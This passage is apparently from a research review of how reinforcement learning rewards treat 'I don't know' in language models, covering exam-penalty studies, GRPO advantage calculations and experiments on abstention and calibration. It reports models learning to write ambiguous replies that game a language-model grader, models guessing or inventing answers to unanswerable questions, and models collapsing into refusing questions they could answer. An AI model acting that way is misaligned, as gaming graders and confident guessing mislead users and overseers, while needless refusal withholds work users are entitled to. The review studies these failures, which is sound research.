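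These results bear on an older dispute about whether to tell students to answer every question. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, proved that under formula scoring a rational student who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by leaving a blank. They also argued that good instructions are very hard to write for students who are not fully rational or who have other goals. They proposed counting only right answers, which gives everyone a reason to answer every question. Arnold and colleagues disagree with the advice to answer everything because their students scored higher when they left a few questions blank than when they left none.

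The two findings are compatible. On a true-or-false question, a student who thinks "true" is probably wrong can switch to "false", so a student with accurate beliefs always has at least a 50% chance of being right. Arnold's students gained by dropping some answers because those answers were wrong more often than right. They had been misled on some questions, but they doubted those answers enough to pick them out when told how many to drop. The researchers could calculate that number only with the answer key, which a student taking an exam doesn't have.

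### What else a penalized score measures

A penalty can give different scores to two students who know the same amount if one skips more questions. In Baldiga's experiment, women answered significantly fewer questions than men when wrong answers were penalized, although the two groups were equally knowledgeable and confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 mathematics tests in which a blank earned a point on half the questions and nothing on the rest. Girls left more questions blank than boys in both halves, and the gap was wider where blanks earned a point.

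It is less clear how much this affects final scores. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone (2016) randomly varied which questions carried a penalty in a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women did better than men on questions with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. One possible explanation is that even a good deal of unnecessary caution loses few points under formula scoring. A student who has ruled out only one of five options gives up just 1/16 of a point, on average, by leaving a blank.

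Some exams avoid the choice between answering and passing by letting students express partial knowledge. In elimination testing, students mark the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that, compared with ordinary penalties, this method reduced the share of students leaving at least one blank by 28.3% on average but did not raise the average grade. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes university exams on which students assign a probability to every option, with a scoring rule that makes guessing a poor strategy. The format can also change who does best. In a study reported by Petrova (2026) in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, women scored higher than men when participants were paid for their performance and could spread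 their answers across options according to how sure they were.

### How far the comparison with models holds

The exam evidence most strongly supports a narrow part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal, that people change how often they abstain when the rules are clear. It also supports their view that designers should tell test-takers about a penalty in advance, because the students in Chile followed their instructions.

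The exam experiments measured behaviour on tests, so they can't establish whether years of guessing on exams make people bluff elsewhere. A student who fills in a bubble at random isn't claiming that the answer is true, and the examiner knows that some answers are guesses. Kalai and colleagues suggest that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, while language models are always in "test-taking" mode. It is similarly unclear whether a guessing habit learned in RLVR spreads beyond the training questions.

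The decision to drop penalties from the SAT is also weak evidence against using them for models. Arnold and colleagues separate three influences on a penalized score: how much someone knows, how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and how willing they are to answer. An admissions office that wants to compare knowledge has good reason to remove the last two, but they matter to someone who relies on a chatbot for medical information, because they help determine how many false answers it gives. A benchmark could report both a knowledge score and a penalized score with the two-column procedure from Arnold's experiments, in which the model would answer every question and mark which answers should count.

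Human caution is a poor guide to how models will behave under a penalty. Students may fear losing points or a university place, but a model has no stake in its test score. Its willingness to answer depends on its training and the prompt. As the first section described, models were sometimes more willing to answer than their stated confidence warranted, and sometimes less.

The classroom students learned slowly, but they had only two sets of marks to learn from before their last exam. In RLVR, a model makes many thousands of scored attempts, so with a suitable penalty it could learn when to abstain far more thoroughly than a student could from a few exams.

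## How reinforcement learning pipelines treat "I don't know"

A model can learn from RLVR when to abstain only if some step of the training favours abstention. In the published recipes for mathematics, developers choose the questions and the answer format, a checker marks each answer, and the training algorithm compares the marks within a group of answers. Developers then reuse good answers as fine-tuning examples and decide which version of the model to keep. In the recipes described here, none of these steps gives credit for "I don't know".

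### Questions, format and checker

Developers begin by choosing questions that a program can mark. The developers of Skywork Open Reasoner 1, an open model, removed proofs and other open-ended problems, then dropped every question that a moderate-sized model always or never got right (*Calibrated Reasoning*, 2025).

The second filter makes sense under a binary reward, because a group of attempts with identical scores has no effect on the model. But it also removes the questions the model never gets right, on which abstaining would be most appropriate. This would matter if a developer later switched to a reward that favoured abstentions over errors, because the model would have few failures to learn from. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar by varying the difficulty of the training questions under a reward of that kind. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open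 model from Meta, on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it abstained on only 0.5% of test questions. After training on a harder mix, of which it got about 40% right at the start, it abstained on 40.6%.

A formatting reward can make an abstention score lower than a wrong answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) uses a reward similar to DeepSeek-R1's, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for good formatting. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" therefore both earn 0.1 if they follow the required format, but a model that ignores the format to explain why it can't answer earns 0.

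A checker then compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The checker in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) accepts an answer whose text matches the reference, and otherwise uses the program Math-Verify to test whether the two are mathematically equivalent. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues clean up the answer and compare it with the reference using SymPy, a software library for algebra. "I don't know" is not equivalent to any number, so both checkers mark it wrong.

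Checkers also reject some correct answers. Math-Verify returns "false" by default when it hits an internal error, and *Calibrated Reasoning* traces some of these errors to equations it can't handle. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that the model is then penalized for behaviour that deserves a reward. Under a binary reward, the correct answer earns nothing. If the reward also penalizes errors, a faulty checker can teach the model to abstain on questions it can answer.

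### What the group comparison does to an abstention

The first section described how GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score. The algorithm then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average. For an attempt with reward r, in a group with average m and standard deviation s, the advantage is

A = (r − m)/s.

In a group of eight attempts with 2 correct answers, 5 wrong answers and 1 abstention, the binary reward has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, while the other six attempts, including the abstention, each have an advantage of −0.58. If the reward is instead +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the average falls to −0.375 and the standard deviation rises to 0.857, so the abstention has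 an advantage of 0.375/0.857 = 0.44. The table also gives the results for a group with no correct answers.

| Group of eight | Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | Ternary | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |

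The advantages in a group always add up to zero. In the first row, the seven attempts to answer therefore have a combined advantage of +0.58, although five of them are wrong. If the model's tendency to answer rather than abstain carries over between questions, this group strengthens it. In the second row, the same seven attempts add up to −0.44, so that group weakens the tendency to answer.

Under the binary reward, an abstention gets a negative advantage if even one answer in the group is correct. Under the ternary reward, that happens only when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the signal to abstain on hard questions by adding 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. In the example, p is 2/7, so the abstention's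 advantage rises from 0.44 to 0.87. The benefit was modest. The method beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, and each result came from one training run.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that when one reply in a group of G scores differently from the rest, which all score the same, its advantage is √(G − 1) if it scored higher and −√(G − 1) if it scored lower, however large the reward or penalty. If seven attempts abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets −√7, or about −2.65 (last row), whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. Once a model rarely answers a question, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the threshold for answering drops to 50%. A developer who set the penalty at 9 to get a threshold of 90% could end up training the model to answer when it has a 60% chance of being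 right.

Some developers leave out the division. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it for Olmo 3 because it inflates the advantages on questions that are very easy or very hard. Without the division, the lone abstention among seven wrong answers would get an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, and the size of the penalty would matter again.

All of this assumes that the group contains an abstention, since training can reinforce only replies that the model produces. If a model abstains once in every 1,000 replies, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight will include an abstention, and the reward for abstaining has no effect on the other groups. Gao and colleagues saw the extreme case when they trained Llama with a binary reward and then switched to one that favoured abstaining on questions with no correct attempts. The model had stopped abstaining in the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions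 to reward. It finished with no abstentions and 44.5% wrong answers.

One solution is to fine-tune the model on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that this can help a model abstain more often when it should, if the developer applies it carefully.

### Fine-tuning examples and the choice of version

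After DeepSeek-R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this produced about 600,000 examples for fine-tuning. Where a simple rule couldn't check an answer, another model labeled it "correct" or "incorrect". Under either method, an abstention would not have made it into the fine-tuning examples.

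Other parts of the training left more room for abstention. The company added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, some of which could have contained an "I don't know". In the last 400 steps of the final round, it also scored replies to general requests with models trained to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. Whether these steps encouraged abstention depends on what the examples contained and how the scoring models rated such replies.

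Finally, developers choose which version of a model to train further or release. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes such choices. The Allen Institute applied RLVR to the highest-performing versions from preference training. Its 13-billion-parameter model then scored lower than an earlier version on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, so the institute ran RLVR twice more, first on GSM8K's training questions and then on MATH's. It was using accuracy scores to steer training, as Kalai and colleagues say developers do. This doesn't show that the institute rejected a more cautious model, since there may not have been one.

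Choosing a model by its accuracy doesn't have to count against abstention. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* stopped training if the model lost more than 10% on any of ten capability tests, but told the model to make its best guess on the two knowledge tests. With that instruction, Qwen3-8B got 20.6% right on PopQA, up from 20.2% before training. A developer who tests models this way can see whether a cautious model has kept its knowledge.

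### Experiments that change only the reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the reward affects guessing. It trained the same models with the same algorithm on the same questions, taken from the factual question-answering test CRAG, and varied the reward. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, which gives the same advantages in GRPO as rewards of 1 and 0. The ternary reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four factual tests, with and without documents to consult.

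| Setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents | Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents | Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents | Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

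The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention in both settings, but its effect on wrong answers varied. Without documents, the model's accuracy rose by about 5 points and its error rate by 10. With documents, accuracy rose so much that the error rate fell. The second model in the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, gave more wrong answers after binary training even with documents. Binary training therefore doesn't always increase errors, but in all these comparisons it produced far more of them than the ternary reward did.

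Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15.4% of questions when abstaining earned −0.5, 24.0% when it earned 0, and 33.7% when it earned +0.5. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4%, then to 15.8%. These steady changes are hard to explain by anything other than the reward.

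In these experiments, the habit of answering spread from questions a model sometimes gets right to questions it can't answer, a possibility the theory had left open. On a set of CRAG questions that hardly any method could answer, the model trained on the binary reward gave wrong answers almost every time, while the model trained on the ternary reward abstained on 84.5%. Gao and colleagues found that the habit also carried over to other tests. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of questions in NaturalQuestions, a set of factual queries, and 21.8% in BioASQ, a biomedical test. After training with a binary reward on NaturalQuestions alone, it abstained on none in either test.

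*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* extends the evidence to a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. Its method retrieves web pages related to a reply and uses a second language model to check whether the reply contradicts them. A reply with no contradictions earns a reward of 1, so "I don't know" earns 1 too. With this training, the model's abstentions on PopQA rose to 55.2%, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When the researchers used the same algorithm but rewarded general quality, as judged by a language model, the model still got 68.8% of the PopQA questions wrong.

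GRPO's standard KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the original model, limited how far the model could exploit this reward. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to give very short, uninformative replies.

These experiments show that how the reward treats abstention can cause large differences in guessing. They are less informative about why released reasoning models guess. The models in *TruthRL* and *KARL* were not reasoning models, and *KARL* limited answers on factual questions to 64 tokens with no written reasoning. The training questions were factual, whereas most RLVR uses mathematics and code.

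### When abstention takes over

A ternary reward can also fail by making a model abstain too often. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on NaturalQuestions with the same +1, 0 and −1 rewards as *TruthRL*. With their smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every attempt then scored 0, so all the advantages were zero and the model stopped learning. Larger batches avoided total collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training. Qwen2.5-7B ended up abstaining on 83.0% of questions and answering 11.9% correctly, down from 23.0% before training.

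Gao and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, like the one in the last row of the table of advantages. Early in training, these made up most of the groups that affected abstention. Abstaining had a positive advantage in each of them, and there was no correct answer to counteract it.

Che and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to abstain on hard questions also abstains on questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or abstained. On 500 easy questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to less than 0.01 within ten training steps, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In a control run, they removed the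 reward signal from the hard questions only and the probability stayed at 1, so the hard questions had taught the model to abstain on the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

According to Che and colleagues, this kind of collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, and *TruthRL* probably avoided it through its choice of data. The test results fit that explanation. Before training, Llama got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong when it had documents, so answering gained slightly more points than it lost. On NaturalQuestions, where Gao and colleagues saw the collapse, Llama got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong.

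A poor checker, like hard questions, can lead a model to abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based checker, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. Gao and colleagues note that the reference answers in such datasets cover only some of the valid phrasings. If a checker rejects the others, answering can bring a lower average reward than abstaining, even when the model knows the answer. But a model can also learn to exploit a language-model grader. When Gao and colleagues let one decide whether a reply was correct, wrong or an abstention, the model learned to write ambiguous replies that could pass as correct if they included the answer and as uncertain if they didn't. They solved this by first searching replies for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the rest to the grader.

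Several methods try to prevent the collapse by adjusting the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, gives a larger reward for abstaining on harder questions and reduces it when the model abstains too often. In *KARL*, an abstention earns +1 if every attempt in the group fails and −1 if at least one succeeds. *KARL* also uses a binary reward for half of the data in the first stage of training, so that the model keeps trying to answer. Other approaches include adding unanswerable questions, as *Abstain-R1* (2026) does, and rewarding accurate stated confidence, as Damani and colleagues do.

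With this method, Llama got 42.7% of NaturalQuestions right and 16.7% wrong, both better than the original model. Training with a binary reward alone gave 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong, so that model would still rank higher on accuracy.

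## Training experiments on unanswerable questions

Most RLVR uses mathematics problems that have a definite answer. Problems with missing information are therefore a good test of whether the habit of answering spreads to questions that have no answer. No guess can be right, so the model has nothing to gain by answering under a binary reward. A model that answers more of these problems after training on ordinary mathematics has probably carried the habit over from problems it could solve.

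### Solvable problems made unanswerable

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran this test. They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them so that they no longer had an answer. The resulting dataset is Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). The instructions to o3-mini described five kinds of alteration, with an example of each:

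| Alteration | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Delete key information | A sponsored race is 5 kilometers long | The length is missing |
| Make key information vague | Nadine has 20 white pebbles | She has more than 20 |
| Add an impossible condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | It makes them every 0 minutes |
| Ask about something absent | How many marbles does Alex have? | How many does Johnson have? (Nobody in the problem has that name.) |
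| Delete the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | How? |

o3-mini could pick the alteration that suited a problem, or leave the problem alone. It also had to avoid words such as "unspecified" that would reveal the change.

In one altered problem, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. In the original, the integers begin with 1 and the answer is 7. The altered version omits that starting point, so it has more than one answer. A model that had gone through standard training assumed, without any basis in the problem, that there were 18 integers, and answered 37. The numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 do have the required average, but so do 1 to 69 without 7, 18 to 52 without 21, and 10 to 61 without 40.

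The same model, when its training data included some SUM problems, answered "I don't know". Its explanation was slightly wrong because it gave the number of possible combinations as infinite, when only four fit.

### Refusals before and after training

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 200 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and compares each attempt's reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. The reward was binary. Every question came with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer, but that response received no reward on a solvable problem.

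After standard training, the four models refused between 0% and 2% of the 246 human-checked problems in SUM's test set. Refusals also fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 30% to 8%. They fell as well on unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

Standard training could cut refusal rates by more than 80%, according to the abstract, but this is a relative reduction. Before training, the models refused at most about 20% of unanswerable questions on average, so they were already answering most of them.

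The proposed remedy replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares models given standard training with models trained on this mixture.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM, refused | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| UMWP, refused | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
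| SelfAware, refused | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| GSM8K, correct | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| MATH-500, correct | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| AMC23, correct | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models stop refusing unanswerable questions. With the same algorithm, making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable reversed the result in the three larger models. The smallest model's refusal rate rose to about 90% only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable.

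Accuracy fell most on AMC23, by 3 to 10 points. That test has only 40 questions, so 10 points is four questions. The smallest model lost the most there but barely learned to refuse, which suggests that caution was not the only cause. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With half unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

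The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, and the prompt specifies the exact phrase that counts as a refusal. A model that explained the missing condition in other words would have counted as a failure. The experiment also can't show what happens when a user doesn't mention abstaining.

The training data also contained errors. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 of o3-mini's problems and judged about 87% to be unanswerable, so training may have rewarded the model for refusing some problems it could solve. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), which reuses SUM for supervised fine-tuning, warns that imitating SUM's "I don't know" labels, which come without any reasoning, could teach a model to give that reply to everything. Its researchers therefore had another model write out the reasoning first.

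### AbstentionBench and the stages of Tulu 3

SUM covers only mathematics and a single form of refusal. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, combining 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers tested 20 models and mostly report recall, which measures how often a model abstained when it should have.

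An abstention here can be a request for clarification, a correction of a false premise or an answer with clear caveats. The language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified replies as abstentions or not, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Its prompt stated whether the question called for abstention, which could have influenced its classifications.

The best-known result is that reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that this average comes from two pairs of models. Abstention recall was 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 46% for the version that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It was 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and 43% for s1.1, a reasoning model built on it. These are drops of 20 and 28 percentage points, so the reported 24% is their average in percentage points.

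Neither pair tests RLVR directly, because both reasoning models learned by imitating written examples of reasoning and had no RLVR training of their own. They may have picked up the habit of answering from a teacher model trained with RLVR, or from examples that contained few abstentions. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of the non-reasoning GPT-4o.

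Tulu 3 comes closer to isolating RLVR because its developers released the model after each stage of training. These are the averages for its two sizes:

| Stage | 8B: recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: recall | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
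| After RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

RLVR lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that RLVR degrades abstention, but this evidence is weak because the differences are small, there was only one training run per model size, and the judge is imperfect. The results also don't rule out a larger effect from longer RLVR or in models that, unlike Tulu 3, write long chains of reasoning.

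The prompt may partly explain why these results differ from those of Shi and colleagues. In the SUM experiments, the prompt for every training question gave the model a fixed phrase for refusing. Using that phrase on a solvable problem never earned a reward, so training had many opportunities to discourage it.

Reasoning length can also affect abstention, separately from the training reward. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots, some of which a robot should decline. GPT-5.4 models abstained less at higher reasoning settings, but the setting had no consistent effect on o1.

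### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

In one of its failures on AbstentionBench, s1.1 is asked how fast the top of a ladder sliding down a wall is moving when it is 3 meters above the ground. The question omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. In its reasoning, the model writes that the length isn't given. It then tries 5 meters and other lengths, none of which leads to any of the four answer options, and picks an option anyway.

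In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They told the models in the prompt not to make extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of SUM's test problems.

In many of the other replies, the model gave no false answer but repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. The version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did this on 55% of problems and invented an answer on 28%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 36% and 17%. A low abstention rate is therefore a poor indicator of how often a reasoning model hallucinates, and an incentive to guess doesn't obviously explain why a model would run out of tokens without answering.

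Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an answer, to test whether the models had recognized the flaw. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it could correctly abstain when interrupted. The models could also often explain why a problem was unanswerable, but this is weaker evidence because the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

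The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones using the models' internal activations during reasoning. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes were more than 80% accurate. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a problem is answerable, but not that the models use it when deciding what to reply.

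In the next experiment, when a probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, the researchers inserted a strict instruction to stop and abstain if anything was missing. Abstention on SUM rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 points.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap by examining what the models wrote. It tested two reasoning models on questions from mathematics, science, history and medicine, and used a language model to judge whether their reasoning mentioned the missing information. The reasoning mentioned it in 45% of cases for one model and 53% for the other, but the models abstained in only 19% and 21% of cases.

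Gu and colleagues then trained both models with GRPO on a mostly mathematical set of complete and incomplete problems. Abstaining earned 1 on an incomplete problem and −1 on a complete one. The results suggest that much of the gap depends on what training rewards:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed missing information | 45% → 65% | 53% → 69% |
| Abstained | 19% → 53% | 21% → 64% |
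| Abstained, as a share of cases noticed | 41% → 81% | 40% → 92% |
| Correct on complete questions | 92% → 90% | 98% → 96% |

The training made the models better at noticing missing information, as well as more likely to act on it once they had noticed it. Another method, which made the model decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, raised the share in the third row above 99% but lowered accuracy on complete questions by 4 to 5 points.

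Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed no more than about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. In a comparison of six reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions, abstention lagged further behind answering in the reasoning models. The researchers attribute this to reasoning fine-tuning as a whole, which includes more than RLVR.

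Evidence on the newest commercial models is more limited. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was present. The experiment recorded only final choices, so it can't show whether the models detected that the correct option was missing.

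### Flawed questions and unknown facts

A model should decline the blackboard problem however good it is at mathematics, because more than one answer fits, and it can check this by finding two. With a stranger's birthday, whether to decline depends on whether the model has learned the date, so it has to estimate its own chance of being right.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes treating both failures as cases where the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. This describes the blackboard example well, since 37 is the correct answer for a set of 18 integers. It fits the birthday example less well, because "September 10" is an incorrect answer to the question the user asked.

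If the two skills are related, training on one should help with the other. Shi and colleagues present the rise in refusals on SelfAware, from 1% to 94% for Qwen2.5-7B, as a sign that training on mathematics teaches a model the limits of its knowledge. But they used only questions that nobody can answer, so the result shows transfer to a new subject but is little evidence that the model can recognize when it doesn't know an ordinary fact. They also tested answerable questions only in mathematics, and a model that had learned to refuse anything that didn't look like a solvable mathematics problem would have scored just as well on SelfAware.

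Transfer in the other direction has somewhat better support. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems that had answers but were often too hard for it. A correct answer was worth 1, an abstention c and a wrong answer 0. Each problem came with a sentence about how careful to be, which matched one of five values of c from 0 to 0.8. To avoid a collapse into constant abstention, the researchers maximized

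(1 − c) log P(correct) + c log(1 − P(wrong))

instead of the average reward. When c is below 1, the first term falls without limit as correct answers become rare, which keeps up the pressure to solve problems. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting produced wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% at c = 0, and accuracy was only 3.1 points lower.

Arora and colleagues then tested the model on AbstentionBench without further training. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and needless abstentions, rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model of the same size, scored 0.59. Learning to give up on problems beyond its ability seems to have helped the model with flawed questions in other subjects. Some of the improvement may come from the instruction to be cautious, which a model could follow without this training.

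*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides the most direct test of transfer to unknown facts. It trained a model to state its confidence using mathematics alone, then tested it on SimpleQA's factual questions. The trained model was significantly better calibrated than the original, and its calibration was similar to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It got very few answers right, so it could have achieved this result by stating low confidence on every question, but its confidence also compared well with other models' at separating right answers from wrong ones.

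## Training experiments on stated confidence

A correctness-only reward gives the same score to two replies with the same answer, even if one adds "99% sure" and the other "40% sure". Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculated that a model loses no reward by misstating its chance of being right. Overconfidence after such training must therefore have a cause other than a reward for the stated number. The model may have been overconfident before training, or something else in the training process may have raised its confidence.

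### Confidence before and after training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning switched off, on mathematics problems using GRPO and a binary reward. They report that its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and that a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The overconfidence figures are averages over five mathematics tests, and they come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own text. The paper doesn't specify which kind of confidence the first pair of figures describes. The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence, and the results were different:

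| | Token probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Overconfidence measure | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Stated confidence became less overconfident, though it also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Even the rise in overconfidence for token probabilities is doubtful. The paper defines its overconfidence measure as the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins, so it can't be larger than the ECE. But after training, the measure was 0.362 and the ECE was 0.248. The calculation may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins, in which case the figure could rise while total overconfidence fell.

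Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B with a binary reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six tests outside the training domain.

Accuracy explains most of this difference. It rose from 40% to 63% on HotpotQA but only from 53% to 54% on the other tests. The trained model's ECE matches its error rate in both settings, and its AUROC is 0.50, as one would expect of a model whose stated confidence is always 100%. The untrained model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93%. Confidence therefore rose by about 7 points in both settings, while accuracy rose by more than that only on HotpotQA.

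Some of those 7 points may come from how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. They told the untrained model to analyze its confidence and state it in its reply. The trained model wrote only its reasoning and answer, and the researchers then added the start of a sentence about its confidence and had it fill in the number. When they instead had the trained model analyze its uncertainty first, its ECE on the six other tests was 0.39, about the same as before training.

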